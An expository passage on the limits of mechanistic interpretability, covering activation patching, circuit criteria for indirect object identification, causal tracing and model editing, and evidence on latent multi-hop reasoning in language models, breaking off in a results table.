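# Limits of locating multi-step reasoning and emergent behaviour inside neural networks

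## What it means to locate a behaviour inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the method the finished network uses. Researchers therefore try to infer what a part of the network does by intervening on it and watching how the output changes.

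Much of this work aims at *localisation*, which means showing that an identified small set of parts carries out a given behaviour, such as naming the city where a landmark stands. Researchers use the word for several different claims, some much harder to establish than others. To tell them apart, the reader needs some knowledge of how a language model computes and of the experiments that researchers run on it.

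### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). One run through the network, from text to probabilities, is called a *forward pass* and yields one token. To write a sentence, the model runs repeatedly, with each new token added to the text before the next pass.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

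Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the picture of this process that most of the field now uses. Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector. They read from it and add their output to it, so that the vector is a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the *residual stream*. At any position, then:

final state = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

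A final matrix turns the last state into one score per token, the token's *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because that matrix is linear, each logit splits into one direct contribution from each head and each MLP, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The split is exact only if one treats the normalisation steps between layers as a fixed rescaling.

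A head affects the answer directly, through its own term in the sum, and indirectly, because later parts use its output to compute their own. Its term alone therefore doesn't measure its full contribution. Information also always has a way around any given part, because whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call this route the bypass. An experiment that changes one head leaves the bypass intact.

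A *component* here is any part of a network that researchers can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP block or a single neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argued that networks do not naturally divide into the units their architecture suggests, because a neuron or a head may respond to several unrelated things. A claim about where a behaviour is located is always relative to the list of parts the researcher chose beforehand.

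### Activation patching

In *activation patching*, the standard experiment, researchers replace a component's activation with the value it takes on another input and measure the change in the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome".

In the clean run, the experimenter runs the model on this prompt and saves its internal activations. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, here "The Louvre is in". In the patched run, the model processes one of the two prompts again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the other prompt, and the model recomputes everything downstream. If the output shifts towards the other prompt's answer, the component carries some of the difference between the two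 prompts. The experimenter repeats the patched run for every component of interest.

Patching can go in two directions. *Noising* puts a corrupted value into a clean run, to find out what breaks the behaviour. *Denoising* puts a clean value into a corrupted run, to find out what restores it. Write *a* for the clean input and *a'* for the corrupted one, M for the component, and Y for the measured output. In Y(a, M(a')) the network runs on the clean input while the component has its corrupted value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the two effects as follows:

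NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))

PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

NIE, the natural indirect effect, is the output lost through noising. PIE, the pure indirect effect, is the output regained through denoising. A common choice for Y is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. With invented numbers for a single head, the four runs might look like this:

| Run | Rest of the network | The head's value | Y: "Rome" minus "Paris" |
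|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Y(a) | Colosseum | Colosseum | 4 |
| Corrupted, Y(a') | Louvre | Louvre | −4 |
| Noised, Y(a, M(a')) | Colosseum | Louvre | 3 |
| Denoised, Y(a', M(a)) | Louvre | Colosseum | 0 |

Here NIE = 4 − 3 = 1 and PIE = 0 − (−4) = 4. The two prompts differ by 8, so the head accounts for an eighth of the difference by NIE and half by PIE. The measures disagree whenever the head's effect depends on the rest of the network, for instance because another head can supply the same information in the clean run.

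Names for these quantities vary between papers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "indirect effect" for the noising quantity, and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses "causal indirect effect" for a version of the denoising quantity. The quantity labelled PIE above is the one Judea Pearl named the "natural indirect effect" in 2001.

The corrupted prompt determines which components a patching experiment can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre exposes the components that process the landmark. Swapping the English prompt for "Il Colosseo è dentro" exposes the ones that track the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" exposes the ones that select which fact to recall. The experiment misses components that respond the same way to both prompts, no matter how much the answer depends on them. A patching result therefore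 describes a contrast between particular prompts, and it can easily fail to hold for prompts the researcher did not try.

### Ablation and circuits

Researchers also test what happens when they remove a component's contribution, which is called *ablation*. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a kind of constant. They used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. If a head outputs a name, the average keeps the fact that it was a name but loses which name it was. The third option is to substitute the activation from a single other input, which is noising again. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic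 Interpretability*, report the argument for noising, which is that zeros and averages can push a network into states that no real input would produce.

A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network, made of components and the connections between them, that reproduces a behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. Wang and colleagues found the best-known example by studying indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and they proposed three criteria for judging it. All three use F, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. F(M) is its value for the full model, and F(C) is its value when only the circuit C is intact.

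*Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model, so the gap between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46 and the full model scored 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

A circuit is *complete* if it includes everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues motivate this criterion with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. They therefore require that removing any subset K of the circuit leave the circuit C and the model M performing similarly, so that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for large gaps found some as high as 3.09,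 or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was clearly incomplete by this test.

*Minimality* requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary components. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components such that removing v after K changes the score noticeably. All the heads passed, but the threshold was low, since for some heads the change was only around 1% of the full model's score.

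### Four meanings of "located"

A researcher who reports having located a behaviour may be making any of four claims. The weakest is *mediation*, which means that the effect passes through particular parts of the network, so changing their activations changes the output. One patching experiment can establish this. *Sufficiency* means that the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, and faithfulness measures this. *Necessity* means that the network cannot produce the behaviour without those parts. *Uniqueness* means that no other set of parts would pass the same tests.

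Sufficiency has two meanings, because Heimersheim and Nanda also apply the word to denoising, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run. They imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean value brings the behaviour back, because that value already reflects the head's output. Restoring "Nobel" as an input to the head and "Peace" as an input to the neuron also works. Denoising thus finds a slice across the circuit, and the same circuit has several slices. Sufficiency in the circuit sense is a stronger claim, because it requires the components to produce the behaviour with the rest of the network ablated. The neuron alone would fail this test because it would lack useful input.

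It still does not deliver uniqueness, even together with mediation and necessity. Suppose a network answers correctly only if part A works and at least one of parts B and C works as well. Take the set {A, B}:

- Corrupt both parts and the answer changes, so the effect passes through them.
- Ablate C, the only thing outside the set, and the network still answers. The set suffices.
- Ablate A and B together and the network fails, since nothing can stand in for A. The network needs the set.

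But {A, C} passes the same three tests. Someone who found {A, B} first and stopped there would correctly describe one way the network can produce the answer but miss the other. The completeness criterion would reveal the omission, because removing B makes the pair fail while the full network still produces the answer using C. This check is easy with three parts but infeasible with 26.

B is not individually necessary, because C can replace it, so it matters whether necessity applies to the set or to each member. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies its necessity score to the set, measuring how much performance is lost when all of it is ablated. The survey adds that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

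Uniqueness is the claim that researchers most often leave unstated. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the literature assumes uniqueness, and presents evidence against it from GPT-2. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) had already reported several circuits for the same behaviour in networks small enough for every candidate to be enumerated. Mediation is easy to show, but showing it establishes rather little. Most published localisations fall between the two, so it helps to check which claim each one's experiments tested.

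### One step and several

A *hop* is one step of a reasoning chain, such as looking up one fact about one entity. Completing "The Colosseum is in" takes one hop, while completing "The official language of the country where the Colosseum stands is" takes two, from the Colosseum to Italy and from Italy to Italian. Italy, the unstated intermediate answer, is the *bridge entity*.

A *single-step task* requires one hop, or one choice among items already in the prompt, and its answer is one token. Steps are counted in the reasoning, regardless of how many layers the network uses. Indirect object identification is single-step because it only requires picking one of two names, even though it uses attention heads in many layers and some of those heads feed others.

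A model can handle several hops in two ways. In *latent reasoning*, it does every hop within one forward pass, with no intermediate text. If it uses Italy as an intermediate result, some layer has to produce that result early enough for later layers to use it. In *written-out reasoning*, also called chain of thought, the model writes its steps as text before it gives the answer. Each new token takes another forward pass, and the text written so far becomes part of the input.

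Patching fits single-step tasks well because they involve one pair of prompts, one output token and a single number to compare. Written-out reasoning fits less well because it spans many tokens. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-discovery methods trace the computation behind one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to isolate and summarise. Latent reasoning can still be studied at a single output token, but its steps depend on each other, since a component that performs the second hop can only do its job if something else has completed the first. These differences raise the question of whether success on single-step tasks carries over to either kind of multi-step reasoning.

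## Single-step tasks and why causal methods succeed on them

Two studies from 2022 set the pattern for much of the later work. One traced how a model recalls facts, and the other mapped the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) one attention head at a time.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of denoising. The clean run used a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The corrupted run added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering correctly. They then repeated the corrupted run once for each combination of token and layer, restoring the clean state only there,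 and measured how much probability "Seattle" regained, which is the PIE with that probability as Y.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points, which was a new finding. States at the very end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

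To find out which components of the layers mattered, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They then repeated the tracing with the MLPs at that token frozen in their corrupted state. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs, so the early states must have been working through the middle MLPs. They concluded that these MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

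They tested this by editing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats one MLP weight matrix W as a lookup table in which a key vector k stands for the subject and a value vector v for what the model recalls about it. It inserts a new fact by adding a single correction:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys found in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v and W's current output for k. On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Plain fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so the edit's success rate alone is weak evidence about where the model stores facts.

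### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues studied a smaller model and smaller components, individual attention heads. IOI has a simple solution: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. They used *path patching* to find the heads that carry out these steps. This method replaces only what a head sends along a chosen route, which separates the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The corrupted prompts used the same template but with three unrelated names.

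Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They found three *name mover heads* that directly raise the logit of the right name. These heads attend from the end of the sentence to earlier names and copy them. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to, which may reduce the loss when the model is wrong.

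Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. The S-inhibition heads depend on *duplicate token heads*, which detect that John has already appeared, and on *induction heads*, which detect the same thing with help from *previous token heads*. The nine heads in these last three groups mostly pass on the position of the first "John" and very little about the name itself. Patching in a wrong position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching in a different name at the same position did less than 8% as much.

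That accounts for 18 of the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues found the other eight only when they ablated all three name movers together, expecting the behaviour to collapse. The logit difference fell by just 5%, because *backup name mover heads* took over the copying. They suspect that the backups formed because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Ablating one head at a time would have missed the backups, and later work has measured such interactions in this circuit directly. Similarly, removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the behaviour. The circuit does not explain their role.

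If the model finds the subject by its repetition, as the circuit suggests, repeating the other name should confuse it. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, when the sentence "Mary had a good day" was added before the one in which John gives away the milk. With a third mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

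### What the two tasks have in common

Factual recall and IOI share five conditions, and chains of steps break some of them.

| Condition | What it does for the method | Latent reasoning | Written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | Gives one number to compare after each intervention | Kept | Broken: steps and answer span many tokens |
| Fixed template | Gives each position the same role in every prompt, so researchers can swap and average activations | Kept | Broken: the two runs write different text |
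| Counterfactual prompt that differs in one respect | Ties any change in output to that difference | Strained: one change alters several intermediate results | Broken once the texts diverge |
| One dependency to trace | Lets researchers interpret a component's effect in one way | Broken | Broken |
| One forward pass | Keeps cause and effect inside one fixed graph | Kept | Broken |

In the question about the official language of the country where the Colosseum stands, replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre changes both the country and the language, so a component that responds to the swap could be doing either hop. Unlike IOI, this task requires further pairs of prompts to separate the two hops, such as the Brandenburg Gate and Schönbrunn Palace, which stand in different countries with the same official language.

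Even on single-step tasks, the results of causal methods can depend heavily on the prompt template. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", but to layer 12 with "You can find" and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". In a larger test, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) used variants of four standard tasks, including IOI, that changed the syntax, complexity or domain but kept the rule for the right answer. It found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. The faithfulness of one circuit, for recalling the first item in a list, fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. A circuit found on one template may therefore explain little about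 how the model handles others.

There is less evidence on the one-token condition. In *IBCircuit* (2026), a new circuit-finding method did better than an older one on IOI but worse on a task where the model must name any year later than a given one, possibly because that task has many correct answers.

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a model that browses live websites and sometimes tries to click on things that are not there. This case breaks most of the conditions at once. When they tried to make matched pairs by deleting the valid action from the page, the model made the error in only 38% of cases, and the two runs then diverged too far to compare further. Adjusting the most promising set of heads and MLPs fixed 8.9% of the errors and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions. Pushing the activations along one learned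 direction fixed 85% and spoiled 7%, although the effect weakened considerably after a small change in prompt format. The behaviour therefore responded to intervention, but attempts to trace it to particular components mostly failed.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localisation methods, lets researchers compare tasks on one scale. It includes IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions (ARC) in an easy and a hard set. All of these tasks have short, fixed-format answers.

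For each method the benchmark builds circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them, and scores each by

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the model gets f = 1. The *circuit–model distance* is the average gap between f and 1 over all sizes, so 0 is best, and randomly chosen circuits get about 0.7. Circuits with more than a tenth of the connections make up nine-tenths of this average. A low distance therefore doesn't show that a small circuit is enough.

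The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task opened the benchmark to outside teams, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported the results. Llama-3.1 8B is the only model with a benchmark score on every task:

| Task | Training examples | Best distance in MIB | Best shared-task entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 51,800 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| IOI | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
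| Multiple choice | 110 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| ARC, easy | 2,251 | 0.11 | none |
| ARC, hard | 1,119 | 0.18 | none |

The match gets worse on less-studied tasks. Part of the reason may be that the harder tasks have far less data for finding circuits. The model's accuracy explains less, since Llama gets 92% of the multiple-choice questions right, about the same as for arithmetic. On smaller models, the shared-task entries improved some of the best distances by about 0.01. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), who entered the shared task, found in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 on IOI switched between helping and hurting when they scored different samples of the data.

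A second track tests whether researchers can find a particular intermediate quantity. On the multiple-choice task, methods located the position of the right option in Llama, and swapping it changed the answer as predicted in up to 94% of cases. They did much worse on the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Swapping the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should turn 42 into 32, but even at the best layer, such swaps worked as predicted only 65% of the time, and the shared task did not improve on that. Either the methods can't isolate the carry, or Llama doesn't add the way schoolchildren do. Arithmetic nevertheless has the best circuit score of all, so a circuit can evidently match the model's answers almost perfectly while its intermediate steps remain unclear. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to study chains of reasoning this way. The shared task did improve results on other quantities,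 but those gains came from more flexible methods, and Arad and colleagues warn that these can find variables the model does not use.

Averages also hide that the 26-head IOI circuit explains GPT-2 small's successes well but its failures poorly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Four IOI circuits, including the 26-head one, gave the model's answer on 97–99% of the prompts it gets right but on only 11–42% of those it gets wrong. Adding heads at selected positions to the 26-head circuit raised its share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75%, with almost no loss on the other prompts.

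### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer and how well ROME could overwrite the fact there. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is largest.

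They found that a larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so its results may leave little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance was still unexplained, yet tracing accounted for at most 3.2 percentage points more. It added the most when the editing task copied the tracing set-up, with noise on the subject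 and the true answer as the target.

Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where information about a fact is carried during a forward pass, but they distinguish this from where an edit works best. They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit at one layer is not good evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit.

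Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given location. They found that such edits at random locations could change behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model, and concluded that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

Later results on choosing layers are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing results layer by layer in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The results matched almost exactly in one model (a rank correlation of 0.98) and poorly in the other (0.33). The high correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers and doesn't measure whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge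 Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that layers chosen by tracing beat the last three layers on four of five measures, though the last three are a weak baseline. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses layers by gradients instead. *Moir* (2026) still relies on tracing, even though it found that the peak in one model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

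Causal tracing supports mediation, one of the four meanings of "located". It doesn't show that a fact is stored in only one place, and editing can't show this either. Edits also often fail to carry over to questions that need the changed fact as one of several steps.

### Were the tasks chosen because they can be located?

Researchers chose these tasks partly because they are easy to study. Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because an interpretable algorithm solves it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it again for having "the right shape", meaning a one-token answer, a controlled template and an existing literature. *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls it the most-replicated task in circuit discovery. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most work on editing similarly concentrates on facts because they are the easiest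 case. If researchers study behaviours they expect to locate and publish the ones they do locate, the published record will make localisation look easier than it is. This selection does not make the IOI circuit wrong, but it limits what we can infer from the circuit about other behaviours.

MIB provides the best existing check, since it includes multiple choice and ARC because hardly anyone had studied them. Circuits for those tasks matched Llama less well than circuits for IOI did, but far better than random ones, so the methods are not limited to their showcase examples. But both tasks still have one-token answers, fixed formats and matched counterfactuals, so the results show only that the methods work on unfamiliar content when the task structure is familiar. The poor transfer between templates and the failed attempt on web browsing suggest that this structure matters a good deal.

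A stronger test would draw behaviours at random from ordinary text, fix the method and the threshold for success in advance, and report every failure. The worry would be much weaker if researchers then succeeded about as often as they do on hand-picked tasks, but it would be justified if success depended on how many of the five conditions a behaviour met. Relaxing one condition at a time, while keeping the model, its accuracy and the amount of data the same, would take less work. Adding a second hop to a factual question is an obvious first step, because the template, the one-token answer and the single forward pass can stay the same.

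## Several reasoning steps inside one forward pass

A network answering a two-hop factual question may need an intermediate result that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To locate the reasoning, researchers have to find that result, show that later computation depends on it, and identify the parts of the network that produce and use it. In the most influential account, successive groups of layers carry out the hops.

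### The hop-aligned hypothesis

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". Written as composed functions, the question is

capital(state(Dallas)) = capital(Texas) = Austin

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, give the general form. A chain of k hops starts from a subject e₀ and applies the relations r₀, r₁ and so on, one at a time:

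e₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = Fᵢ(eᵢ, rᵢ), for i = 0, …, k − 1

In the Dallas question, e₀ is Dallas, e₁ is the bridge entity Texas and e₂ is the answer, Austin. The *hop-aligned hypothesis* extends this description of the question to the network. It holds that a separate group of layers carries out each Fᵢ, in the order of the hops. Early layers would turn Dallas into Texas, and later layers would combine Texas with "capital" to get Austin.

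If this is right, Texas should be present in the activations at an earlier layer than Austin. If an experimenter replaces the network's representation of Texas with that of California between the early and later layers, the later layers should compute capital(California), and the model should answer "Sacramento" even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. A model that had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin would still answer "Austin".

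### Early evidence from two-hop questions

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To look for the first hop, they compared this prompt with one about the singer of "Thriller". They multiplied the residual stream at the end of the description by the network's final matrix. This technique, the *logit lens*, shows what the model would predict without the remaining layers. In the smallest model, mentioning the right song raised the score for the bridge entity's name in up to 71% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This peak came in the last layer, too late for a second hop to use, although the score had been rising through the layers before it.

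For the second hop, they tested whether changing the activations to strengthen the recall of Stevie Wonder moved the model's predictions towards those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 60% of cases. Both tests succeeded together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But 40% is also roughly the rate expected if the two successes were independent, since 0.7 × 0.6 is 0.42. Results varied widely between question types, and for up to 23% of types the evidence for both hops appeared in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

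*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examines the order of the hops with questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". It uses *Patchscopes*, a tool that copies an activation into a separate prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the activation counts as encoding him. On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 of 32 on average, at the end of the song's name, and the answer at layer 13.5, at the end of the prompt. This is the predicted order, though Patchscopes found the bridge in only 46% of these questions.

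The model also failed many two-hop questions even though it answered each hop correctly as a separate question. In these cases both entities appeared later, at layers 11.9 and 17.2. Biran and colleagues suspected that the bridge sometimes appears only at layers that no longer hold the fact needed for the second hop. They tested this with *back-patching*, which reruns the prompt and inserts an activation from a later layer at the same position in an earlier layer. The information then passes through the earlier layers a second time. Across six models, at least one back-patch produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions.

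These percentages are upper bounds, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. However, when they back-patched the end of the prompt in Llama 2 13B, most successes came from moving late activations into early layers, as the explanation predicts.

### Why a fact may need two copies

Nobody knows exactly which facts and questions were in a commercial model's training data. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training 8-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts. One experiment used 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each. The training data included every fact on its own, but only 95% of the facts were also used in two-hop questions. The tests used new two-hop questions built from that 95% and others built from the remaining 5%.

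After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of the training questions right but at most 9.2% of new questions built from the same facts. After roughly fifty times as much training, it answered almost all of the new questions correctly, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. It never improved on questions built from the other 5% of facts, even after 2 million steps, although it had learned each of those facts individually.

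Patching and the logit lens showed that by layer 5 the network had found the bridge entity and stored it at the position of the first relation. The layers above combined it with the second relation to get the answer. Before grokking, changing the stored entity had little effect on the answer, so the network had probably memorised the answers to whole questions. The effect grew considerably as the network learned to generalise.

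This structure also explains the failure. The lower layers hold a copy of each fact for the first hop, but a transformer's layers don't share weights, so the upper layers need their own copy for the second. They learned copies only of facts that had been the second hop of some training question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this asymmetry. Its network eventually answered correctly when only the first hop used a fact from outside the two-hop training questions, but it failed whenever the second hop used such a fact.

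Zhang and colleagues also replaced the network's representation of the bridge entity with its representation of the same entity taken from an unrelated fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer stayed correct, so the network had come to represent an entity the same way however it had reached it. Accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. They then built a network that ran the same four layers twice, so that both hops used the same weights. It generalised to every kind of question, including those the earlier network had failed on.

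The hop-aligned hypothesis describes these small networks well. But the facts are random, so the network can't use ordinary associations between names to guess an answer. Text about real people and places contains many such associations, and a large language model could use them to answer without finding the bridge.

### Swapping the bridge in larger models

The Dallas experiment tested a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate substitute for the model in which 30 million *features* replace the neurons. Features are units that are usually inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers then traced how the features influence one another on a given prompt to produce an *attribution graph*. In the graph for the Dallas question, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to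 promote "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers checked it by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers switched off the Texas features and switched on the California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

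The hypothesis predicts this result, which shows that the two-step path can determine the answer. It doesn't show how much that path contributes without intervention, because a strong enough intervention towards California could also override a direct association. The Dallas prompt was also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

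Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports similar swaps in newer Claude models. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains the method, which the researchers call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it measures how a small change to the residual stream h at that layer changes the final state, at the same position or a later one, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

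J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by the network's final matrix gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The logit lens skips the first multiplication and so assumes that every layer encodes words the same way. Anthropic calls the activity patterns that correspond to these words the *J-space*.

When the model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the J-space partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed the answers to four questions, about the capital, language, continent and currency. If the model had kept a separate representation of the country for each question, the same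 edit could hardly have changed all four answers.

Anthropic also removed the most active J-space patterns throughout the text. The model's performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The damage was therefore fairly specific to tasks that need intermediate results. Because Anthropic removed the patterns everywhere, the experiment cannot show which layers carry out which reasoning step.

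These experiments are strong evidence that some large models compute a bridge entity and use it. However, they locate the bridge in a pattern of activity, not in a small set of components. Far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary ones, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network. Researchers may therefore be able to find and control an intermediate result even when the components that produce and use it are widely spread.

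### When the answer becomes readable first

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two-hop questions. Liu and colleagues extended the search to four hops using MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions whose intermediate facts are labelled. They studied GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions where the model answered both the full question and each individual hop correctly. They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable. Each cell in the table gives the average layer for the first bridge entity, read at the subject, followed by the average layer for the final answer, read at the end of the prompt.

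| Model and readings | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, all readings | 4.4 / 8.4 | 3.6 / 5.1 | 5.4 / 9.5 |
| Llama 3, all readings | 4.6 / 10.1 | 4.1 / 4.6 | 5.6 / 4.2 |
| Llama 3, closest 10% for each question | 5.4 / 11.5 | 4.7 / 7.4 | 5.9 / 5.1 |

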